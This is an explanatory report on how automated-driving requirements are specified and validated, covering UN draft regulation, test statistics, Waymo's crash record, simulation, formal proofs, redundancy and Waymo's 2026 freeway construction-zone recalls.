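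Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists five main duties that the January draft of the rules imposes on manufacturers: an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a safety case, in-service monitoring and reporting, and a recorder for safety-relevant data. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, across the system's whole operational design domain.

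The January draft said little about driving itself. Sidley quotes a requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and another that it detect and respond to objects and events "relevant" to the driving task. The draft contained no numerical performance requirements. The questions about mascots and miss rates all depend on what "relevant" means, which the manufacturer has to work out in the safety case.

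This is a reasonable response to the two gaps. A table of distances and error rates would have looked more rigorous, but manufacturers would have built cars to pass it. Without one, inspectors have less to measure against, and in 2026 the drafters were still working out what to use instead. One proposal for the guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain their interpretation, taking national differences into account, by modelling a reference driver, describing good driving behaviour, or both. No approach would count as better than another, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement using different ideas of a competent and careful driver.

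A collision doesn't by itself show whether a car complied with the requirements. The reporting rules gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet them, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises a proposal to delete the example because some collisions are somebody else's fault and others are unavoidable, as when a road user suddenly appears. That reasoning is correct, so someone must judge each collision against a standard that the text doesn't specify. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out a more basic problem in September: some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. It asked whether to align the assessment section, simplify it or remove it.

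Countries can also add their own detail. China's representative told the drafting group in January that her country's rules build on the UN text with more detailed provisions (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

### End-to-end driving models

Some developers now train a single end-to-end model to do everything from sensing to deciding. Such a model needs no hand-written interface between perception and planning, so it is unclear whether it needs a requirement like "detect pedestrians at 23 m".

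A model that goes straight from images to steering and braking arguably doesn't need the part of the concept specification that lists object classes. Engineers invented such lists so that one program could pass information to another. Somebody had to decide whether a man on a scooter is a pedestrian because the planner needed a label. The model can respond to him without one, and if the car gives him enough room, it hardly matters how the model would have classified him.

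However, someone still has to specify the required behaviour, including how much room to leave, how slowly to pass a school at drop-off time, and what to do when no option is safe. An end-to-end model learns what to do from recordings or from rewards in simulation. This brings back the problem of using data as the specification, now for the whole driving task.

A purely end-to-end model also gives engineers no intermediate outputs to inspect. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the wrong forecasts to the changing labels. With an end-to-end model, they would have had only the input images and the braking commands. When a test car using such a model stops correctly for a pedestrian, engineers likewise can't tell whether it responded to her or to the brake lights of the car ahead. If it responded only to the brake lights, it might not stop for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

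Developers can train the model to report objects as an additional output and then set requirements for that output. But the model may report a pedestrian correctly and still choose its path without using that report, so accurate reports are evidence about driving only if the driving depends on them. A separate check that can veto unsafe plans avoids this problem, because the reported objects then affect what the car does. Waymo's learned system keeps explicit objects partly so that a separate layer can check its plans. Adding such a check also reintroduces an interface, so developers must again decide what information it should carry.

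Regulators have only begun to consider end-to-end systems. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the issues with these systems, then discuss possible special requirements, and only then amend the rules. The Japanese paper says the systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. Its concerns are that people can't see how the model decides, may be unable to reproduce what it did, and struggle to find the cause of an accident. All three concerns are about checking behaviour and explaining it afterwards. End-to-end models therefore remove some requirements that were only a convenience, but the main requirement remains, and there are fewer points in the system at which to test it.

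### Is machine learning the cause?

Engineers disagree about whether the difficulty comes from the street or the software. Philip Koopman, who compiled the list of objects and events with Fratrik, said in a 2024 talk that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is the traditional development process, drawn as the letter V. Along the first arm, engineers break requirements down into ever smaller parts, and along the second they test each part against its requirement. If the process is rigorous, they have good reason to expect a safe system before testing starts, and the tests check that expectation. A trained network has no written requirement for each of its internal parts, so much of the first arm is missing.

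Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is not the only obstacle to breaking requirements down into detailed specifications. Developers of any automated car have to foresee situations in an open context, and if the top-level requirements are incomplete, even a careful breakdown will leave the detailed ones incomplete too. They accept that some problems are specific to learned components. Engineers can't follow the reasoning inside a network, small changes in its input can cause large changes in its output, and its behaviour depends on the make-up of the dataset. But they object to treating the whole difficulty as an "AI problem". Theirs is a position paper, which supports the argument with an invented example and no experiment.

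An incomplete specification and a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read can each cause trouble without the other. Even if hand-written rules could replace every network in a city car, which nobody knows how to do well, the developers would still have to decide how the car should respond to mascots and people at the kerb, and they could still forget to account for hidden areas. If a neural network drove a vehicle in a fenced yard, the specification would be nearly complete, but nobody could read the network's reasoning, and it may still mistake a worker for a sign in one frame out of many.

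The Tempe crash fits Nolte and colleagues' view better than one might expect. The system was designed to discard a pedestrian's earlier positions when the label changed, and to wait one second before braking. Engineers could have read both rules in the code. But the unstable labels came from the perception system, and the NTSB's account doesn't show whether a different classifier would have kept them stable.

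The disagreement narrows when writing the requirement is separated from showing that the car meets it. Nolte and colleagues are right that the open context is the main obstacle to writing the requirement, and banning neural networks would not complete any of the definitions in this section. The properties of learned components matter much more for showing that the car complies, because an engineer can't inspect a network for the intended rule and has to infer its presence from what the car does. The two problems are also connected, since developers turned to machine learning largely because nobody could write down what a pedestrian looks like.

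## What testing and formal proof can establish

Once a developer has settled on a requirement, however incomplete, it still has to show that its car meets it. The most direct way is to drive on public roads and count what goes wrong. The developer doesn't have to list situations to test, because they arise in ordinary traffic.

### How far a car must drive without a failure

If a car fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

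e^(−r × n).

A car with failure rate r has a 5% chance of driving n miles without a failure when r × n is about 3 (2.996). If a car drives 3 ÷ r miles without a failure, statisticians therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this rule to traffic deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Driving that distance would take a test fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 mph.

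Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Its chance of passing is 22%, compared with 5% for a car exactly as safe as the average driver. A car must be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. One death does not end the test, but it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The formula also assumes that r never changes, so strictly, the miles count only for the software version that drove them. Developers are often right that most updates change very little, but they have to judge that from the code because the mileage doesn't show it. If an update introduced a fault that caused one death per 100 million miles, ruling it out by driving would take 300 million miles with the new version, however far the old one had driven.

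A new city or a new vehicle raises the same problem. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Its published safety figures come from cities that get little snow, so they are not much help in judging how its cars will perform in a Denver winter.

### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. Waymo has since driven nearly their distance of 275 million miles in service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Understanding AI put the total a year earlier at 96 million. At that year's pace, the fleet would need about 19 months to drive 275 million miles on a single version of its software.

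Crash counts alone are misleading when a fleet is growing. According to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but it also put many more cars on the road. The company therefore compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

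| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

(Waymo publishes the first three rows as percentages and differences, from which the counts follow.)

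Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They count every vehicle in a crash, whoever was at fault. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by human mileage would understate the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

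Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and scale up the figure for human drivers accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82%, but without such a correction.

The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and the researchers lack the mileage data to adjust for time of day. The record therefore shows that Waymo's cars do better than the traffic around them, which is an easier standard than the UN's competent and careful driver. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers overall and 90% lower than those of drivers in recent models.

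### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's method has passed peer review. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to Waymo's summary. Kusano works for Waymo, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) notes, and peer reviewers assess the method but do not recount the crashes. However, Waymo publishes its data files, and federal rules require it to report its crashes, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

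The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 977 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported between 2021 and 2024. They excluded incidents off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. Only 22% of the 736 met that standard, including doubtful cases.

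Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). With 64 crashes, sampling error alone means the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

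This is the best outside evidence, though it is not fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions, the judgements were subjective, and the paper is a preprint. It covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems fair.

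Waymo's crash totals combine many software versions, but subtracting an earlier total from a later one partly separates the older versions from the newer ones. Understanding AI reported 34 airbag crashes in the first 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million. There were about 46 in the next 175 million miles, or 0.26 per million. This doesn't prove an improvement, because the crash counts are small and Waymo has revised its methods over time, but it gives no sign that the updates made the fleet worse.

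### Outcomes still too rare to judge

Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, which is enough to show a large reduction. Allowing for chance in the count of three, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, with a 15% chance of having none. Some kinds of crash are also too rare to show a clear difference. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that chance can easily explain.

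Deaths are the hardest to judge. A human driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that hit an empty Waymo and killed a man. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates the crash to January 2025. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo. A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, happened after the period the figures cover. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

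Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate between 0.09 and 2.7 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 is within that range, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts people killed rather than fatal crashes, and covers all kinds of road. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, which it doesn't report separately.

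Waymo had driven none of these miles when it first sent out a car without a driver. The company doesn't use them to argue that its system is safe enough. It makes that argument in the safety case it prepares before each release, which has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

A crash rate gives no indication of how many kinds of situation a fleet has never met. A method from statistics can estimate how often it will meet new ones. Suppose that a developer's staff sort 100,000 recorded encounters into types, and that 40 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next encounter is of a new type as

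types seen once ÷ encounters = 40 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0004.

About 4 in every 10,000 further encounters will therefore be of a type that the developer has not recorded.

This works because an encounter picked at random from the 100,000 can stand in for the next one. It counts as new if its type appears nowhere among the other 99,999, which is true of exactly 40 encounters, or 4 in 10,000. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 cases, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 2 and 6 in 10,000.

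The estimate has three weaknesses for a developer. It applies only while the streets stay the same, so a move to another city or the arrival of delivery robots can suddenly raise the figure. It also depends on how finely the staff divide the types, because the label "object in lane" counts a mattress and a sofa as one type. Finally, it doesn't show whether a share of four in 10,000 is made up of ten unseen types, which the developer could hope to find and fix, or 50,000, which would be too many.

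### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this last difference decides whether finding and fixing failures on the road can make a car safe. The table compares two cars that each start out failing once per million kilometres, one from 10 equally likely causes and the other from 100,000. Each car's developer drives it 100 million kilometres, sees about 100 failures and perfectly fixes the cause of each.

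| | 10 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per failure from one cause | 10 million km | 100 billion km |
| Causes found in 100 million km | 10 | About 100 |
| Risk removed by fixing them | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Distance needed to remove half the risk | 7 million km | 69 billion km |

In the second case, nearly every failure has a different cause, so fixing 100 causes leaves 99,900, and the car still fails about once per million kilometres.

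Real systems presumably have both kinds of cause. If each kind accounts for half of the risk, the failure rate falls by half during the first 100 million kilometres and then almost stops falling. Extrapolating from the early progress would therefore greatly underestimate later failure rates.

The developer can tell which case it is in by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the log of failures. This estimates the share of future failures that will have a new cause as the share of logged failures whose cause appears only once. With 10 causes, each appears about ten times among the 100 failures, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 causes, nearly all of the 100 failures have a cause that appears only once, so the estimate is close to 100%.

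Koopman's argument is weaker if a single fix can address many causes, and some fixes do. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which helps with any object that is hard to classify. A rule to slow down for any solid object in the lane works for both mattresses and sofas. If 100,000 causes share a few hundred underlying weaknesses, the developer has far fewer things to find. Nobody can tell from the mileage how many of the rare causes general fixes will address, and a fix can also create new causes. Waymo's figures show that the total risk can be low, but the remaining risk could still be spread over very many causes.

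### Staged and simulated scenarios

Pedestrians rarely step out from behind a van in ordinary driving, but a test team can stage the event with a dummy every few minutes and simulate it thousands of times an hour. Scenario-based testing describes such an event with a few variables, such as the pedestrian's speed, her distance from the car when she appears, the car's speed and the road's grip. Ten values for each of five variables give 100,000 combinations, which is feasible in simulation but not on a test track. Ten variables would give ten billion, so engineers test only a sample of the combinations, with more samples where the outcome is close to a collision.

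They can then estimate a crash rate by calculating, for each scenario,

how often it occurs × the share of runs that end in a collision,

and adding up the results. If a pedestrian steps out once per 1,000 km and 3 of 100,000 runs end in a collision, this scenario contributes 3 collisions per 100 million km. Showing a rate that low on the road would take 100 million km without such a collision. The saving is real, but it depends on the simulated pedestrians behaving like real ones and on the simulated car perceiving as badly as the real car does. Scenarios that nobody listed add nothing to the total.

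Crash records are a good source of test scenarios because no engineer had to imagine them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver in turn. It reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes people have, but it leaves out failures particular to automated systems, such as two automated cars in a row misjudging the same towed pickup.

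Perception is the hardest part to simulate. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain that sensors interact with the real environment in ways that are hard to reproduce, so real-world tests remain essential. They adopt a definition in which any test has four ingredients. For the requirement to detect pedestrians, these might be:

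- a criterion, such as "finds pedestrians at 23 m often enough";
- a metric, such as the share of pedestrians missed;
- a scenario, such as a wet street at dusk;
- a reference, meaning knowledge of where the pedestrians really were, for example from a second and better set of sensors.

Engineers can record the raw sensor data once and run every new software version on it, which makes perception tests easy to repeat after an update. But the recording is fixed, so it doesn't show what the sensors would have detected if the car had braked earlier.

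Engineers often test the planner in simulation without simulating the sensors. The simulator holds the true position of every object, and a perception error model distorts this information before the planner receives it. The model shifts positions, swaps class labels, removes some objects and adds false ones, at rates measured in real drives, so that the planner is tested on errors like those it will meet on the road.

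The timing of errors in the error model matters as much as their average rate. A real detector can miss the same pedestrian for a whole second, but a model that drops pedestrians from each frame independently will almost never produce such a long miss. A planner that passes a million simulated runs with independent errors may never have been tested on this dangerous case. The model also contains only errors that somebody has observed. If no engineer has seen a network label an armchair as road, the simulation will not include that error.

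### What "coverage" can mean

Developers often report how much of the possible driving their tests cover, but the percentage depends on what they divide by. A team that has run 950 of the 1,000 scenarios on its list has covered 95% of the list. If it tried only a few values of each variable, however, it has covered a tiny share of the possible combinations. The share of recorded driving that matches a scenario on the list is a more informative measure, because recordings can include situations the list lacks.

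All three measures concern what the team has already written down or stored. Only the Good–Turing estimate here refers to future driving. In the earlier example it gives a coverage of 99.96%, since an estimated 4 in 10,000 encounters will be of a new type.

That measure still counts encounters without accounting for how dangerous they are. Suppose the car fails dangerously in one of every 100 million encounters of a known type, and in one of every 1,000 of a new type. If new types make up 0.04% of encounters, then every 100 million encounters will include about 1 dangerous failure from known types and 40 from new types. Nearly 98% of the risk then comes from the new types, which the tests don't cover. These rates are invented, but a car will usually handle something worse if it hasn't been tested on it, so counting encounters will tend to understate the risk from new types.

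### Tests that share the design's mistake

Even a thorough set of tests can support a false conclusion. Poddey and colleagues observe that engineers usually derive their tests from the same model of the world they used for the design. If the model is wrong, the tests contain the same error, and the car passes. They call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence, which somebody may notice.

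The developer in the earlier example assumes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. If its simulator is built on the same assumption, all 100,000 simulated pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and the car stops for every one. Simulating a million more would make the estimated collision rate more precise but no more accurate.

The shared mistake can enter through any of the four parts of a test, including the reference, which is easy to overlook. If a developer saves money by having a larger network of the same kind label the test recordings, and both networks fail to detect people in dark coats, the test will count "empty lane" as the right answer even when such a person is standing there.

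Poddey and colleagues also describe a case in which the assumption is false but nothing bad has happened yet. For example, the test district might have no shops that tempt people to cross in the middle of the block, so both the tests and ordinary traffic seem to confirm the assumption. If a bus stop then opens opposite a supermarket and people start crossing there, the car becomes unsafe, even though its software hasn't changed and it still passes all its tests.

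A developer can reduce the danger by letting outsiders choose some of the tests. Hoss and colleagues describe a limited example in the UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, under which the approval authority's technical inspectors select and vary the details of the test scenarios. The inspectors have less reason to share the developer's blind spots, though they still may.

Road mileage is better protection against wrong assumptions, because what happens on a real street doesn't depend on them. But it protects only on streets like those where the fleet has driven. Statistical conclusions need a representative sample, and Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody can show a sample is representative of a changing environment without first having a valid analysis of the car, its purpose and its surroundings. This is nearly circular, because the sample was supposed to check that analysis.

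### What a proof covers

A formal proof doesn't sample situations. It derives mathematically that something can't happen in any situation that satisfies the assumptions, including combinations that no tester would think of trying. The rule for following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an example. A car that follows another at 50 km/h with a gap of 25 m will not run into it, provided that:

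1. perception has reported the car ahead, with its distance and speed inside known error bounds;
2. the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s²;
3. the following car responds, accelerates and brakes within the limits that the rule assumes for it;
4. the computer and the brakes carry out the planned manoeuvre.

Perception error is hard to handle in a proof because it has no hard limit. Engineers can set a bound at three standard errors, but a normally distributed error exceeds that 0.27% of the time. At ten independent measurements a second, this happens about every 37 seconds. A bound of five standard errors would fail about once in 48 hours of driving, and one of six about once in a year and a half. Actual failures would be more frequent, because large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts. Wider bounds also require the car to keep longer gaps from other road users.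 A bound on position error doesn't help when perception misses an object altogether.

If a proof shows that collisions of a certain kind can happen only when an assumption fails, they can't be more frequent than such failures. Suppose perception errors exceed their assumed bounds once per 100,000 km, other road users exceed their assumed limits once per 50,000 km, and the brakes underperform once per million km. Assumptions then fail 10 + 20 + 1 = 31 times per million km, so the proof guarantees at most 31 such collisions over that distance. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 2.5 police-reported crashes per million km. Most failures of an assumption will cause no collision, so the true rate would be far below 31, but the proof doesn't show how far.

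A second proof cannot guarantee the assumptions of the first, because of the deductive gap. Poddey and colleagues conclude that engineers must design the car to tolerate deviations from what they expect, for instance by keeping it well within safe limits.

Proofs can still expose mistakes in the planner's logic that testing would miss. They also replace the vague question of whether the car will ever cause a collision with narrower ones that engineers can answer by measurement, such as how often the car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². If a separate layer checks each plan against the proven rule, the developer can replace the learned planner without repeating the proof.

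Researchers can also prove statements about a neural network itself, typically that its answer will stay the same if the brightness of an image's pixels changes by less than a small, fixed amount. Such a proof rules out some strange failures, but a pedestrian who turns sideways or opens an umbrella changes the image by much more than the proof covers.

### Two channels that can fail together

Redundancy promises very low failure rates without very long tests. Suppose a car has two perception channels, say one with cameras and one with lidar, and each misses one object in 10,000. The planner reacts if either reports something. If the channels miss objects independently, both miss the same one with a probability of

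0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as dense smoke. The joint misses are then

0.01 × 0.0001 + (0.99 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000001 + 0.00000001,

or about one in a million. The shared 1% makes the pair a hundred times worse, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from it. Making each channel ten times better would reduce the joint misses only tenfold if the shared portion stayed at 1%, and not a hundredfold as under independence. Reacting to either channel also adds up their false alarms, so the planner has to cope with about twice as many.

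Both channels can fail together for several reasons. They may have been trained on the same data, with people lying down left unlabelled. Fog and dirt can affect both. Both may depend on the same clock, power supply, calibration or written requirement. Using sensors that work on different physical principles removes some of these shared causes, but using two networks that differ only in their training runs removes very few.

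Showing that two channels fail independently also takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, showing that one channel misses no more than one object in 10,000 takes 30,000 test objects without a miss. If both channels pass this test, their rates can be multiplied to give a joint rate of one in 100 million only if the second channel does no worse than usual on the objects that the first has missed. To show that it fails on at most 1% of them, engineers need 300 misses by the first channel, all of which the second catches. At one miss in 10,000, that takes 3 million objects, and it supports a joint rate of only one in a million. Showing full independence takes 30,000 such misses, which requires 300 million objects, as many as testing the pair directly.

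## Finding wrong assumptions after release

Tests and proofs can't show whether all the assumptions behind a car are true, so a developer has to release it without knowing. An assumption that holds at release can also fail later. Validation therefore has to continue for as long as the cars drive.

Gansch and Adee describe development as a control loop. The developer observes the street, builds a model of it, changes the car according to the model, and observes again. They cite a theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If the developer's model leaves out kangaroos, the developer will not change the car to handle them. Once the cars are in service, their drives supply many more observations, but somebody has to look for the ones that contradict the model.

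### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Engineers have long used four methods to deal with hardware faults, and Gansch and Adee apply them to uncertainty. Prevention avoids uncertainty, for example through a simple design or a narrow operational design domain (ODD). Removal finds and closes gaps in the model, during development or by observing cars in use. Tolerance keeps the car safe despite the remaining uncertainty, for example with overlapping sensors or a network that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left, which the developer needs to know before deciding on a release.

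Gansch and Adee assess only some of the combinations in the table. The other entries follow from their definitions.

| | Aleatory | Epistemic | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A fenced yard has fewer chance events | Fewer conditions need data | Fewer unlisted things appear, if someone controls who enters |
| Removal during development | Only through a better model | More data | Only gaps that an analyst thinks of |
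| Removal in use | Only through a better model | More data, from real streets | Well suited, once the missing thing has appeared |
| Tolerance | Wider gaps to other road users | Sensors with different weaknesses | Hardly any effect |
| Forecasting | Calculation from the model | Statistical ranges | A rough rate of new encounters, but not what they will be |

Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, because it makes further measures unnecessary. They add that prevention and removal aren't enough in an open context, so the car also needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen situations. But they also say that tolerance hardly copes with ontological uncertainty, since developers can build in only what they know. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true. For example, a car that brakes for any solid object in its lane will stop for a mattress that nobody listed. The same rule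 doesn't help when a police officer outside the lane holds up a hand, because the car has to interpret the gesture. Out-of-distribution scores extend tolerance somewhat, but only to things that the software flags as unusual.

That leaves removal in use as the main remedy for what the model lacks. Its drawback is that somebody has to encounter the missing thing before the developer can fix the model. At best, the developer notices it in an encounter that did no harm.

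### Assumption monitors

An assumption monitor is a measurement, taken in normal service, that shows whether a written assumption still holds. The developer states the assumption in a form that an observation could contradict, chooses a signal, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what to do when the signal crosses it. A deviation counts as an incident even if the car hit nothing. UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles, calls these measurements safety performance indicators.

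To test the assumption "no vehicle enters a coned-off freeway lane", the developer needs a signal that doesn't depend on the software being checked, because a car that fails to recognise the cones will record an ordinary lane change. The developer can compare each car's logged position with the road authority's list of closures, run a different detector over the recorded images after the drive, and collect reports from passengers, police and remote staff. Traffic patterns can also help, since a lane that is empty for a kilometre beside a full one is probably closed.

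The threshold depends on how often the developer expects the assumption to fail. "No vehicle" can't be strictly true of a large fleet, so suppose the developer tolerates one entry per 100,000 closures passed, and the fleet passes 2,000 closures a week. The expected number of entries is then 0.02 a week, which gives a 2% chance of at least one in a given week and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of two or more. A sensible rule would be to start a review on the day of the first entry and to take the fleet off the affected roads after a second within a week. If the assumed rate is correct, reviewing first entries leads to about one needless review a year.

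This arithmetic treats the entries as independent, but several cars with the same software may reach the same closure on the same night. Two entries with one cause are weaker evidence about the overall rate than the 1 in 5,000 figure implies. However, they give more reason to act within minutes, because the next car to reach the closure will probably do the same.

A monitor can also count events that can precede entry into a closed lane. At 105 km/h (65 mph), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 85 m to stop, so the developer could record every case in which the software recognised cones only within 85 m. If that happens 100 times as often as an entry, the fleet should produce two cases a week. If nothing had changed, the probability of six or more cases in one week would be 1.7%, so that many would justify a closer look even if no car had yet entered a closed lane.

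The car slows down, leaves the lane when it safely can, and calls for remote help. The operator sends other cars around the closure while engineers look for the cause. The operator also needs a condition for resuming normal routing. By the rule of three, the new software must pass 300,000 closures without entering one to show an entry rate below one in 100,000, which takes this fleet nearly three years. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures, or a week and a half, so a developer who resumes after two weeks without an entry has shown little more than that.

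### Waymo in freeway construction zones

Waymo began freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first documented incidents came five months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June and amended on 2 July, describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. A company safety committee began to review the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

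On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, who rode in one of the cars that month, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and then the car sped up.

On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The company began updating them on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every driverless-capable car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered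 one.

More incursions occurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from later recall documents that there were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the same filing, says that on 6 November Waymo narrowed where the system could operate in order to keep cars out of closed lanes. The three incidents on 9 November happened despite this change, and Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November.

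On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News reports that the DMV pointed to three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, possibly the three of 9 November, and to a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Rivers, the Interstate 280 incident happened one day after the Burlingame entry, and the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

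The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control, each covering 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, the closed-lane recall still had no final remedy, and the cars were staying off freeways.

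Of the 24 entries in the filings, 15 happened on 19 April, 18 May or 9 November. Diverting every later car after the first entry on each of those days would have prevented up to 12 entries. The number would be lower if some cars entered almost together or at different closures. Waymo's committee reacted within a day in both April and May, which is fast for a safety review but too slow to divert later cars the same night.

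### Why the first fix did not hold

According to the June filing, the May incursions happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars each cause affected. For the April events in Phoenix, it mentions only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

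The two causes need different repairs. If a car doesn't recognise cones as a closure, engineers can train it on more closures. If it recognises them and still drives between them, for example to get away from a lorry drifting towards its lane, better recognition won't help. The planner has ranked one danger above another, and that ranking rests on a wrong assumption. Waymo's remedy addressed both causes, but the DMV's statement and Waymo's second recall show that it was insufficient.

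We can only infer why the fix was insufficient. It may have suited the spring closures but not the autumn ones. Tiền Phong describes closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and no list of planned work will include a patrol car that has just started to hold back traffic. Raising the priority of construction zones could also have corrected their ranking relative to some hazards but not others. Or the cars may have met more closures. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, and the November recall includes its sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover.

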